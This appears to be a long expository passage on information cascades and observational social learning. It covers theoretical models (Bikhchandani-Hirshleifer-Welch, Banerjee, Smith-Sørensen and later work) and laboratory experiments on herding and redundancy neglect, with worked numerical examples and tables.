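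Public information released before anyone has chosen can do the same kind of harm. Suppose an agency publishes a report that is right 71 percent of the time, while private signals are right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows the report whatever her signal is, and so does everyone after her. The first two people do slightly better than they would have without the report, but later people do worse, because without it cascades under the own-signal rule would have been right 84.5 percent of the time. A report has to be more reliable than that to help people far down the line.

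The 1992 paper has a more elaborate example in which a public report makes the second person worse off. There are three possible signals, and adopting costs 0.555. Without a report, the first person rejects only if she has the lowest signal, so the second person can learn a lot from her choice. With a report that is right just 51 percent of the time, the first person also rejects on the middle signal if the report is unfavourable. A rejection is then less informative, and the second person's expected gain drops from 0.043 to 0.031, even though she sees the report too.

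Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch conclude that health authorities should not always rush to publish weak findings. Their example is oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A later study contradicted these reports and ended the fad, but another then suggested that oat bran was moderately effective. Publishing strong evidence, such as that on smoking, is likely to benefit everyone.

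### The paper's examples

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch looked for real cases where people acted in sequence, learned from what others did rather than what they said, and faced no penalty for being different. They also wanted the behaviour to vary from place to place for no good reason, to change easily, and to involve people ignoring their own information. They concede that other causes of conformity may also be present in many of their examples.

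Tonsillectomy is one of the better fits for the model. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without support from controlled studies, and in most cases the operation was unnecessary. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others three times as much. Around 1970, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Researchers could explain the English differences only by "medical opinion". A few early decisions in each region could have produced this pattern, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggest that a doctor giving a second opinion should perhaps not be told the first. But doctors trained by the same teachers would also share an opinion, without inferring anything from one another's choices. They could also see how their own patients did, which the model does not allow for.

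Direct experience is an even bigger problem for the examples from farming. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch offer this as a possible wrong cascade that people later corrected. But the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, and the villagers gave it up because they disliked the taste. They may have planted it for the yield and changed their minds when they ate it, without copying anyone. Iowa farmers waited an average of nine years between first hearing of hybrid corn and planting it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch interpret this as a cascade of rejection that ended when better evidence arrived, but farmers who were each waiting for proof would have behaved the same way.

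In one animal experiment, researchers put a stuffed female grouse on an unattractive male's territory, and more females entered it. The male had not changed, so this is good evidence of copying. It does not show a cascade, because the females may have combined what they saw with their own judgement of the male.

In American presidential primaries, voters rate a candidate more highly after favourable polls, after controlling for other factors. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that tactical voting could explain why people vote for a likely winner, but not why they like the candidate more. A desire to be on the winning side could explain both. None of these field examples includes a record of what each person privately knew, so we can't tell from them whether anyone ignored it.

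### Comparison with Banerjee's model

| | Banerjee | Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Every number from 0 to 1, of which one is correct | Adopt or reject |
| Private signals | Some people have none, and a false signal is pure noise | Everyone has one, and no signal is conclusive |
| Payoffs | A reward for the correct number and nothing for a near miss | The gain from adopting minus its cost |
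| How copying starts | Someone without a signal copies an earlier choice | Earlier choices outweigh any single signal |
| Can a wrong herd correct itself? | Yes, if someone has already chosen the correct number and a later signal matches it | No, unless there is outside news or someone who is better informed or refuses to copy |
| Probability of a permanent mistake | (1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)] | (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²] in the binary case, if indifferent people follow their own signals |

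Wrong herds disappear in Banerjee's model if everyone has a signal, because two people then agree only if both are right. In the binary model, two people can easily agree and both be wrong.

Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute the wrong herds in Banerjee's model to its all-or-nothing payoffs. Their own model can produce wrong herds without such payoffs, but only if people choose from a small number of options. If a farmer could plant any fraction of her land with a crop and wanted that fraction to match her confidence in it, her neighbours could infer her belief from how much she planted.

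## Under what conditions do people eventually learn the truth?

In the binary model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, a wrong cascade lasts because nobody has a signal strong enough to outweigh it. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, allow for signals of any strength, people with different tastes and people who choose at random. When there are two states and everyone has the same preferences, they find that everyone from some point on makes the right choice if beliefs are unbounded, but that a wrong herd has positive probability if beliefs are bounded, unless everyone is in a cascade on the right option from the start.

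### Signals that can be arbitrarily strong

Suppose that people decide in turn whether to invest in a project that gains 1 in state H and loses 1 in state L, and that the states are equally likely at first. Each person has a signal s between 0 and 1, the probability she would give to H if she knew nothing else. Its density is 2s in state H and 2(1 − s) in state L. The example comes from Ohio State University's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, lecture notes on the paper. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) describes equivalent signals more intuitively. Each person gets a high or low signal whose precision is equally likely to be anything from 1/2 to 1 and is known only to her.

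If the social belief is q, a person invests when s is above 1 − q. This has probability q(2 − q) in state H and q² in state L, so an investment changes the odds on H to

q/(1 − q) × (2 − q)/q = q/(1 − q) + 2.

Each investment therefore adds 2 to the odds, and after n investments in a row the odds are 2n + 1 to 1. In state H, where the project is good, the next person refuses with probability 1/(2n + 2)². These probabilities shrink so fast that a run of investment may never end, and the chance that everyone invests from the first person on is 2/π, or about 64 percent. In state L, where the project is bad, the probability of a refusal is roughly 1/(n + 1). These probabilities add up to infinity over an endless line of people, so a run of investment is certain to end.

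The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an argument that covers every unbounded signal. If the social belief settled short of certainty, some people would still have signals strong enough to go against it. Both options would then continue to attract a steady share of choices, and that share would differ between the two states. Anyone counting the choices could work out the state, so the belief could not have settled short of certainty.

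With this change to the model, people still end up in a herd, but the herd they end up in always chooses the correct action, and nobody is ever in a cascade.

### A wrong herd without a cascade

Now suppose that the signal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in state H, and has density 3/2 − s in state L. The best possible signal, s = 1, multiplies the odds on H by 2, and the worst, s = 0, multiplies them by 2/3, so private beliefs are bounded. A cascade of investment would require odds of at least 3 to 2, or a social belief of at least 60 percent, because at lower odds someone with the worst signal would refuse to invest.

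The social belief approaches 60 percent but never reaches it. It rises from 50 percent to 57 after one investment, 59.3 after two and 59.8 after three, and each further investment closes about three quarters of the remaining gap. Some signal is always low enough to make the next person refuse, but such signals become so rare that from some point on nobody receives one. Smith and Sørensen call this a limit cascade. It looks the same as a cascade to an observer, and the herd may be wrong in either case.

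The probability of a wrong herd follows from a property of Bayesian beliefs. In state H, the expected odds of L against H never change, although the actual odds do. They start at 1 and end at either 2/3, in a herd of investment, or 2, in a herd of refusal. If π is the probability of a herd of investment, then

1 = π × 2/3 + (1 − π) × 2,

so π is 3/4, and a good project fails to attract a herd a quarter of the time. The same calculation in state L shows that a bad project attracts a herd half the time. On average the herd is wrong 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 43.75 percent for someone who relies on her signal alone.

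The table shows what one refusal does after a run of investment.

| Investments in a row | Bounded: belief in H | Chance that the next person refuses | Belief after a refusal | Unbounded: belief in H | Chance that the next person refuses | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 20% | 48% | 75% | 16% | 30% |
| 2 | 59% | 5.4% | 50% | 83% | 7.4% | 31% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.35% | 50% | 90% | 2.8% | 32% |
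| 8 | 60% | 0.001% | 50% | 94% | 0.9% | 33% |

A refusal after a long run of investments is rare, but it cancels the whole run, because everyone knows that only a very strong signal could have caused it. In the bounded case, the person's signal must have been close to the worst possible one, which moves the odds from 3-to-2 back to even. In the unbounded case, it must have outweighed all the earlier evidence, so later people conclude that the project is probably bad, even if a thousand people have invested. Herds therefore remain fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stressed, and here a single ordinary person can cause the reversal.

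This depends on everyone being rational. Suppose one person in twenty refuses regardless of what she knows. In the bounded example, a refusal then lowers a social belief of 59.8 percent to 57.7 percent, instead of to 49.9 percent. Further into the herd, people attribute almost any refusal to someone of this kind and ignore it.

True cascades can also occur with continuous signals. Ban and Koren study signals whose precision is spread evenly between some minimum and 0.8. A cascade can start if the minimum is at least 0.62, but not if it is lower. When nobody's signal is very weak, each choice reveals enough for the social belief to outweigh even the strongest contrary signal.

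### How general is the result?

No data set could show whether beliefs are bounded. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, nobody can distinguish a world where extremely strong signals are extremely rare from one where they do not exist. They regard the choice between bounded and unbounded beliefs as a matter of convenience for the modeller. The choice matters much more for what happens in an endless line of people than for what the first few dozen do.

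Unbounded beliefs are harder to achieve with more than two states. Suppose a crop's true yield is low, medium or high, and each farmer observes it with a normally distributed error. A very high reading makes a farmer almost sure the yield is high, but no reading can make her almost sure it is medium. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and Liu (2021) therefore examine preferences and signals together, and find conditions under which people still learn to choose correctly.

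Strong signals may also fail to lead people to the truth if people dislike uncertainty about how much others know. The survey describes a model by Chen in which people know the precision of their own signals but not of anyone else's, and judge each option by its worst case. Someone considering going against the crowd worries that its members were very well informed, so cascades can occur even with unbounded signals.

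Banerjee and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch blamed wrong herds on people's indifference to those who come after them. Smith and Sørensen (1997), in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, examine what would happen if people did care. With bounded signals, wrong herds can still occur. To reveal a signal, a person must sometimes take what looks like the worse option, and once the social belief is strong enough, the benefit to later people no longer justifies doing so. The more weight people give to the future, the longer they keep revealing their signals, and the probability of a wrong herd falls towards zero as that weight approaches its maximum. Smith and Sørensen compare the line of people to a single impatient experimenter, like the shop in Rothschild's classic model, which tries two prices without knowing how well either will sell and may settle permanently on the less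 profitable one.

### How long does learning take?

Even when people eventually learn the truth with probability 1, they can make mistakes for a very long time first. In the unbounded example, if the project is bad, the first person refuses three times out of four, but the first ten people all invest with probability 3 percent and the first hundred with probability 0.3 percent. Because this probability falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the run, the average number of people who invest before anyone refuses is infinite.

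Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, measure speed by how fast the logarithm of the social odds on the true state grows. If people could see one another's signals, it would grow in proportion to the number of people so far. When they see only choices, it grows more slowly than that for any signal distribution. Some distributions come as close to the faster rate as one likes, but normally distributed signals lead to much slower growth.

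Suppose that signals are normally distributed around +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2, so that a person alone is right 69 percent of the time. With visible signals, the log odds grow like t/2. With visible choices, they grow like

√2 × √(log t).

By this formula, the choices of the first thousand people contain about as much evidence as seven signals, and those of the first million about as much as ten or eleven. A person who sees a long run of identical choices follows her own signal only if it is extreme, and extreme signals are very rare under a normal distribution. Later people therefore expect almost every choice they see and learn little from it.

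Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also calculate the average time until the last mistake. It is infinite with normal signals but finite if very strong signals are common enough, which disproved an earlier conjecture by Sørensen that it is always infinite. Many changes of direction are very unlikely with any signal distribution, so when learning takes a long time, it is usually because one run of wrong choices lasted a long time.

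The information externality therefore slows learning even where wrong herds eventually end. A researcher who sees a few hundred people in a row make the wrong choice may be unable to tell whether the run will ever end.

### Finely graded choices

Ali showed that bounded signals do not prevent learning if every small change in belief changes people's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that when the number of options is large but finite, cascades take longer to start and are more often right, but one always starts eventually, and it may be wrong. People also make their choices coarser than necessary, for instance by placing share orders in round numbers.

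Learning can be slow even when people choose from a continuous range of actions, if they see each other's actions imperfectly. In a model by Vives, people see only a noisy measure of others' average action. As they learn more from this measure, they give less weight to their own signals, which makes those signals harder to detect through the noise. Nobody herds or enters a cascade, but the information externality remains.

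### Seeing only part of the past

People choosing a restaurant don't know the full history of who went where. Academia Sinica's *Confronting Theory with Experimental Data and vice versa* (2009), a set of lecture slides, presents a model by Çelen and Kariv in which each person sees only the choice just before hers. In Gale's investment model, which is otherwise the same, the third person's threshold after two investments is −3/4. In Çelen and Kariv's model, the third person sees the second invest but doesn't know what the first did, so her threshold is −5/8.

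If the second person had refused, the third person's threshold would have been +5/8. A single refusal therefore reverses the behaviour of the next person and, through her, of the people after her. The tenth person has a 7.5 percent chance of choosing differently from her predecessor, and the hundredth has a chance of about 1 percent. These switches become rarer but never stop, so long periods of uniform behaviour suddenly give way to others. This pattern resembles fashion more than a permanent herd does.

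Uniformity also disappears if each person sees a random sample of earlier choices. In a model by Smith and Sørensen that the survey describes, if the samples are small and people have already made different choices, somebody always happens to see a dissenter, so a herd never forms. But people still do not learn the truth if signals are bounded. Suppose each person sees one random predecessor, and at some point this predecessor's choice is more reliable than a private signal. The next person then copies it, so her choice is exactly as reliable as the average earlier one. Everyone after her is in the same position, and reliability stops improving. As in the wrong cascades of the 1992 models, people ignore their own signals and some choose wrongly, but they do not all make the same choice.

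It also matters which choices are visible. Buyers can find out how many people own a Tesla, but not how many considered one and decided against it. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck study people who see only the number of adoptions and do not know their place in line. In their model, a cascade of rejection is impossible because someone who sees no adoptions may be the first to arrive, and if she rejected regardless of her signal, nobody would ever adopt. In a large population, a cascade of adoption is almost certain whether or not the product is good. If people have some idea of when they arrived, they can infer rejections from a low count, and cascades of either kind can occur.

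Sometimes it even makes sense to follow the minority. In a model by Callander and Hörner, some people are better informed than others, and newcomers see only how many people chose each option. An option with an early lead would normally keep it, so the few who chose the other option may well have come late, with good information, and gone against the crowd.

Antić and Pei (2026), in *Informative Imitation*, study people who see only the last m choices before deciding whether to adopt a risky option. People with low costs always adopt it, while those with high costs adopt only if they are confident enough that it is highly profitable. A few people know whether it is, but nobody can see what her predecessors knew or what their costs were. In equilibrium, uninformed people with high costs adopt only if all of the last m people did.

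Suppose that half of the people have high costs, a fifth know the state, and each person sees the last five choices. Five adoptions in a row multiply the odds that the option is highly profitable by 2.5 if uninformed people with high costs never copy, and by 7.2 if they always copy. Copying makes runs longer, so a person who sees five adoptions is probably seeing the end of a much longer run. If the option were not highly profitable, an informed person with high costs would probably have ended that run by rejecting it.

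People therefore have more reason to copy when others copy, even though others' copying does not directly change their payoffs. If people need the odds to rise by a factor of 5 before they adopt, there is one equilibrium in which the uninformed copy and another in which they do not. Everyone is at least as well off in the equilibrium with copying. This reverses the 1992 conclusion that imitation reduces the information available to later people. The reversal requires people to see at least two predecessors, and it can fail if they have to learn from others that the option exists, because copying then keeps people aware of the option in a bad state as well as a good one.

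### Differences in taste

In the restaurant example, everyone is in a cascade as soon as one person has gone to A. Varied tastes prevent this. Suppose the better restaurant is worth one unit more than the other, and a diner's personal taste adds anything from −1 to +1 to her valuation of A, with all amounts equally likely. A diner who thinks A has a 90 percent chance of being better then goes there with probability 90 percent, because only a strong taste for B would keep her away.

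Suppose the social belief in A is 90 percent and signals are right 70 percent of the time. The next diner goes to A with probability 90.6 percent if A is better and 84.2 percent if B is better. The probabilities differ because a few diners like B just enough to be almost indifferent, so their signals decide where they go. Later diners therefore learn very little from one visit to A, but they can learn which restaurant is better from a long record of visits. This is why Goeree and colleagues find that choices eventually reveal the truth, even though signals of this kind would produce permanent cascades if tastes were identical.

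The wrong outcomes in the 1992 models become temporary. But Goeree and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that beliefs may stay concentrated on the wrong state for a long time and then shift suddenly to the right one.

Differences in taste can also prevent learning altogether. Ohio State University's notes illustrate Smith and Sørensen's *confounded learning* with the example of drivers in Texas who choose between a high road and a low road. In state H, the high road is better for drivers to Houston and the low road is better for drivers to Dallas. In state L, the reverse is true. Newcomers see which road earlier drivers took but not where they were going.

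Suppose that half of the drivers are going to Houston and half to Dallas, and that they have the bounded signals described above. The right road is worth 1 to a driver, except that a Dallas driver gains 2 from the low road in state H. When the social belief in H reaches 40 percent, 83 percent of each group take the low road in state H. In state L, 90 percent of Houston drivers and 76 percent of Dallas drivers take it, which is again 83 percent of all drivers. Since traffic is the same in both states, nobody can learn more from it, and the social belief stays at 40 percent. Starting from even odds, the social belief settles there half the time. There is no herd, because both roads stay in use, and no cascade, because every driver still uses her signal.

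Smith and Sørensen prove that confounded learning requires at least two groups with opposed preferences, so that news in favour of an option for one group counts against it for the other. Higher quality, by contrast, makes a restaurant better for everyone, whatever their tastes. This is why varied tastes help learning in the model of Goeree and colleagues but can hinder it here. With opposed preferences and two options, even unbounded beliefs do not guarantee learning. With more than two options, unbounded beliefs rule out confounded learning except by coincidence.

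A similar problem arises when people see the results of others' choices instead of the choices themselves. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) gives the example of parents who notice whether other children fall ill but do not know who is vaccinated. Suppose a dangerous strain infects 60 percent of unvaccinated children and 20 percent of vaccinated ones, while a mild strain infects 40 percent and 10 percent. If 80 percent of parents vaccinate against the dangerous strain and 40 percent against the mild one, 28 percent of children fall ill in either case, so the illness rate does not help the next parent decide.

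Better private information makes this kind of confusion more likely. If parents' own signals are weak, almost all of them act on what is publicly known, so others can guess how many have vaccinated and interpret the illness rate correctly. If the signals are precise, vaccination depends on information that others cannot see. Danenberg and Wolitzky find that learning succeeds with sufficiently noisy signals and can fail with sufficiently precise ones. People do well in the long run when signals are very noisy or almost perfect, and worse in between. In a 1992 cascade, people learn nothing because everyone ignores their own signal, whereas here the outcomes would reveal the state if everyone did so.

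People may never learn which option is better, even when they can see both the choices and the results of those before them. Cao, Han and Hirshleifer describe two options, one that pays either 1 or −1 and another that pays either 2 or −2. If the first people try the safer option and get 1, everyone after them may keep choosing it, and nobody finds out whether the other would have paid 2.

### When the state changes

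Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used their model to explain fads, in which behaviour changes more often than the circumstances that justify it. Suppose that signals are right 90 percent of the time, that indifferent people toss a coin, and that after a hundred people in a cascade of adoption, the state has a 5 percent chance of switching to its opposite. This possibility lowers the social belief in H from 94 percent to just under 90 percent, so the next person follows her own signal. The line ends up in a cascade of rejection with probability 10 percent.

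Behaviour is therefore twice as likely to change as the state, partly because people who return to their own signals may find that the old cascade was wrong from the start. But this example depends on the tie-breaking rule. If indifferent people follow their own signals, the cascade begins at a social belief of 99 percent, and a 5 percent chance of change has no effect on anyone.

When the state can change at any time, even a correct herd is temporary. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith study a model in which the state switches with a fixed probability before each new person decides. If that probability is 1 percent, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and two people in a row have adopted, then about 26 people copy them. By then the evidence is so out of date that the next person follows her own signal. If the state changes often enough, a herd never starts. Wang shows in the same model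 that when the state is quite persistent, actions change more often than the state does, which supports Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's 1992 account of fads.

Signals can also persist while the state stays fixed, for example when successive investors read the same newsletter. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna 2026, University of Tokyo working paper) assumes that each person has some probability of receiving her predecessor's signal and otherwise gets a new one. A herd always forms and is sometimes wrong, as in the 1992 models. If everyone received the same signal, one wrong signal would mislead them all, so more persistence would seem to make wrong herds more common.

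Awaya and Krishna find that as the persistence of the information source increases, the probability of a wrong herd rises gradually and then drops suddenly, in a pattern that repeats without end. The drops occur because people know that their predecessors may have shared a source, so they need to see more identical choices before they disregard their own signals.

Suppose that signals are right 75 percent of the time, that H has a very slight initial advantage, and that the first person rejects. With independent signals, two adoptions in a row are enough to start a cascade. If one person in three gets the same signal as her predecessor, it takes four. The extra choices reveal more signals before the cascade starts. In some cases, a little persistence in signals is better than none.

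People whose signals are more alike may behave less alike until a herd forms. Awaya and Krishna also show that any finite sequence of choices is consistent with rational behaviour for some degree of persistence. For example, an adoption after ten rejections is consistent with a model in which the ten people might all have relied on the same source, such as a newsletter, but it would contradict the simplest 1992 model, in which the first two rejections start a cascade that includes everyone after them.

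## Do people learn from others' choices as the models assume?

Field data on cascades don't record people's private signals, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the state and hands out the signals, so she can see when a person goes against their own signal and whether that was the better choice. In these experiments people do copy one another, but less readily than rational agents would, and most cascades break.

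### Urns and balls

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the binary model into a guessing game. Six people guessed which of two urns the experimenter was using, and earned money if they were correct. Each privately saw one ball, whose colour indicated the right urn with probability 2/3, and then in turn announced a guess to the others. When the early guesses agreed, later people usually followed them, as the theory predicts.

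Participants did not always follow a cascade, however. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed these data in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* and found that people whose ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5 percent of those whose ball agreed with the cascade also went against it, although they had no reason to.

A line of only six people leaves little time for a cascade to break and another to form. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran lines of 20 and 40 students at two Californian universities, and paid $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. They count a cascade as starting when one option first leads the other by two informative choices.

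| Signal precision | People in line | Lines | Lines with an unbroken cascade | Cascades per line | Average length of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 people |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 people |
| 2/3 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 people |
| 2/3 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 people |

If people were rational, each line would form one cascade that lasted to the end, covering about 17 of 20 people or 37 of 40. Only 25 of the 322 lines did this. Signal strength matters a great deal, though, since 28 of 30 lines had an unbroken cascade in one extra session where signals were right 75 percent of the time.

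Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 percent had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the breaks were informative. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right 21 percent of the time, while after a right cascade broke, the next was wrong less than 6 percent of the time. Cascades therefore tended to correct themselves, but slowly, because most wrong ones formed again after a break.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

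In the 1992 models, nobody ever breaks a cascade, so the models give later people no guidance on what to infer when somebody does. Goeree and colleagues use *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and know that others do the same. Suppose that a correct guess pays 1 and that a person, after taking everything into account, believes with probability b that A is correct. Choosing A instead of B raises her expected payoff by 2b − 1. In the logit version of the model, she chooses A with probability

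1 / [1 + e^(−λ(2b − 1))].

The parameter λ measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the better option. The estimate from all four treatments together is 6.12. At that value, someone who is 67 percent sure that A is correct chooses B 12 percent of the time, and someone who is 90 percent sure chooses B less than 1 percent of the time.

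The next table applies this formula to a line in which signals are right two thirds of the time and everyone so far has chosen A.

| Choices of A so far | Social belief in A | Next person chooses A with a signal for A | Next person chooses A with a signal for B | Social belief if she chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 12% | 37% |
| 1 | 63% | 97% | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 60% | 55% |
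| 4 | 75% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| 6 | 78% | 99% | 84% | 65% |

After two choices of A, a rational third person would choose A whatever her signal was. Here she chooses B 40 percent of the time if her signal is for B, but only 2 percent of the time if it is for A, so her choice reveals something about her signal. If she chooses A, the social belief rises a little. If she chooses B, it drops from 69 to 55 percent, and the fourth person then has good reason to follow her own signal.

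This is also why cascades correct themselves. The third person breaks the cascade 28 percent of the time if B is the true state, because most people then have signals for B, but only 15 percent of the time if A is. Goeree and colleagues prove that the social belief eventually reaches the truth, even though signals this weak would lead to permanent cascades among people who made no mistakes. Individuals still make some mistakes even after the evidence is overwhelming.

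The random term in the model could be either a mistake or a private preference for one option. If it is a preference, cascades break for the same reason that varied tastes help diners learn which restaurant is better. Fitting the models to field data also requires some random term, because without one, a single choice that the exact theory rules out would contradict the model.

### Too much weight on one's own signal

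When the evidence is balanced, people follow their own signals more often than mistakes alone would explain. A second person whose signal contradicts the first person's choice should be roughly indifferent. When signals are right two thirds of the time, the fitted model predicts that she will follow her own signal 63 percent of the time. Across the experiment, people in this kind of position did so 85 percent of the time.

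Goeree and colleagues therefore let people count their own signal as α signals. A signal for A then multiplies a person's odds on A by [p/(1 − p)]^α, where rational updating requires α = 1. They estimate α at 2.46, and the model fits far better with this change. With p = 2/3, one's own signal multiplies the odds by 5.5 instead of 2.

Suppose again that two people have chosen A and the third has a signal for B. In the model with α = 2.46 and an estimated λ of 4.23, A is correct 62 percent of the time in this situation, but the third person chooses it only 25 percent of the time. Someone with a contrary signal is more likely than not to follow only after four choices of A in a row, rather than two.

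Stubbornly favoring her own signal costs a subject money but helps the people after her, because her choice reveals more about that signal. Goeree and colleagues find that this makes social learning somewhat faster. The people in Banerjee's restaurant story who always follow their own hint have much the same effect.

The estimate of α depends on what else the model allows. Goeree and colleagues also tried a version in which people differ in sophistication. Some choose at random, some assume that everyone else chooses at random, and others reason further. In this version α falls to 1.81, so part of the apparent overweighting may come from people suspecting that earlier choices were guesses.

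People can be right to distrust earlier choices, because others do make mistakes. A fair test therefore has to judge each decision by how informative earlier choices actually were in the experiment, not by how informative they would have been if everyone were rational. Weizsäcker (2010) ran such a test on data pooled from many experiments. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that he found people still followed their own signals more often than was best for them. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) repeated the test with more data and a modified method and found a smaller bias in the same direction. De Filippis and colleagues later found that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others have chosen.

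Most of these studies infer the weights indirectly, from choices between two options. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured people's beliefs more directly. They used a version of Gale's investment game in which signals can fall anywhere in a range. Each person chose a cutoff before seeing her signal, and she invested only if the signal was above it. Someone in a cascade would set her cutoff at the end of the range, because no signal could change her mind. Someone who joins a herd without being in a cascade sets a less extreme cutoff and then gets a signal on the crowd's side of it. Both people make the same choice, so the researchers needed the cutoffs to tell them apart.

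In theory, people in this game come close to a cascade but never enter one. With signals between −1 and 1, the eighth person in a line of investors would choose a cutoff of about −0.99. To interpret the cutoffs people actually chose, Çelen and Kariv estimated a model, described in slides from Academia Sinica, in which each person is rational with some probability and otherwise picks a cutoff at random. Rational people take this into account. Çelen and Kariv concluded that people give too little weight to earlier choices relative to their own signals, according to *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018).

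### Counting copied choices as independent evidence

People could also make the opposite mistake and trust the crowd too much. Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2010 that people may assume each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private signal, and forget that the chooser had also been watching others. Economists call this *redundancy neglect*.

Its effect is easiest to see when people state their beliefs exactly, since rational people could then recover every earlier signal. Each signal for H counts as +1 and each signal for L as −1. The first person reports her signal, s₁, and the second correctly reports s₁ + s₂. The third person mistakes these two reports for separate signals, adds them to her own and gets 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃. The fourth adds all three reports to her own signal and gets 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

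| How the fourth person treats others | Weight on first signal | Weight on second signal | Weight on third signal | Weight on her own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neglects redundancy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusts others less than herself | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 |

The weight on the first signal doubles with each new person and always equals the combined weight on all the other signals, so later signals can never outweigh it. Once one of them agrees with it, people further down the line move towards certainty in the state the first signal indicated. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, people in 30 percent of lines become practically certain of the wrong state, even though rational people in the same position would be sure to learn the truth.

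Milder forms of the mistake are less harmful. In a model by Guarino and Jehiel, people understand how often each choice occurs in each state but not how that choice depends on private information. They give early signals too much weight, but the excess grows only linearly, and new signals eventually outweigh the early ones.

Angrisani and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these patterns apart. A good is worth either 0 or 100, and each person states the percentage chance that it is worth 100, with a payment that rewards accurate answers. She states it twice, first after seeing only her predecessors' statements and again after receiving her own signal. The first statement shows how much weight she gives to her predecessors, and the change between the two shows how much she gives to her own signal.

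The results match the last row of the table. People gave every predecessor's signal about the same weight, which was below one, while the weight they gave their own signal did not differ detectably from one. In a separate treatment, a single person received the whole series of signals directly and weighted them all correctly. People can evidently combine signals well enough, but they discount other people's handling of signals.

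This changes how to interpret the figure of 2.46. Goeree and colleagues could not tell whether people overweight their own signals or underweight what they learn from others, because a choice between two options depends only on the relative weight given to each source. Angrisani and colleagues find that people underweight what they learn from others, at least in their game. This pattern is fairly harmless in the long run. If every earlier signal counts for the same fraction of its true value, the evidence still accumulates and points to the truth.

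### Where the experiments disagree

Other experiments do find redundancy neglect. In 2004, Kübler and Weizsäcker let participants buy a private signal for a small fee. In theory, only the first person should buy one. A second signal could at most cancel the first and leave its buyer indifferent between the options, so it isn't worth the fee, and everyone else should copy the first person. They estimated how people reason about others' errors without assuming that people's beliefs about those errors were correct. By Angrisani and colleagues' account, participants gave too little weight to earlier choices and also failed to realize that earlier people had been copying. Participants seemed to just count how many people had chosen each option.

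Goeree and colleagues also tested for mistaken beliefs about others' errors, by estimating one λ for how people choose and another for how they think others choose. Once the model included α, the two were nearly equal (4.1 and 4.9), and the improvement in fit from estimating them separately was barely significant. Cavatorta and colleagues also found evidence against simple counting. Some of their participants saw the sequence of earlier decisions, and others saw only how many people had chosen the visible option. People who only counted would have done equally well in both conditions, but participants who saw the sequence did much better.

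An experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker suggests that whether people learn from others' choices as the models assume depends on how hard it is to avoid double counting. Each participant received a number and had to estimate the sum of her own number and those of everyone before her. When people moved one at a time, a large share of the answers were exactly right, and participants did not underweight what others had reported. This version of the task is easy because the latest report already contains all the earlier numbers, so each person only has to add her own.

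In the other version, four people moved at once, each seeing only the reports from earlier rounds. The first four people report their own numbers, and each of the next four adds the sum of those numbers, S, to her own. Together, the second-round reports contain S four times, so someone in the third round has to subtract it three times to get the right total. In effect, she should move away from what the first four reported, but people rarely did this. Agranov and colleagues describe the result as one of the first cases in which social learning was harmful on average, since participants would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors.

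People in a social network face a similar problem, because the same information can reach them by several routes. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020), groups of seven people each received one signal and then guessed the state repeatedly, seeing only their neighbours' previous guesses. In the model, some people update by Bayes' rule and know that others may not, while the rest follow the majority of their neighbours. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of the participants from Indian villages were Bayesian, compared with 50 percent of those from a university in Mexico City. The margins of error are wide, but the two groups clearly behaved differently. They were tested in tightly linked clusters, where people have more connections to one another than to outsiders. When everyone in such a cluster agreed on the wrong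 answer and Bayesian reasoning called for a change, the villagers kept that answer 95 percent of the time and the students 30 percent.

### Misjudging how much others copy

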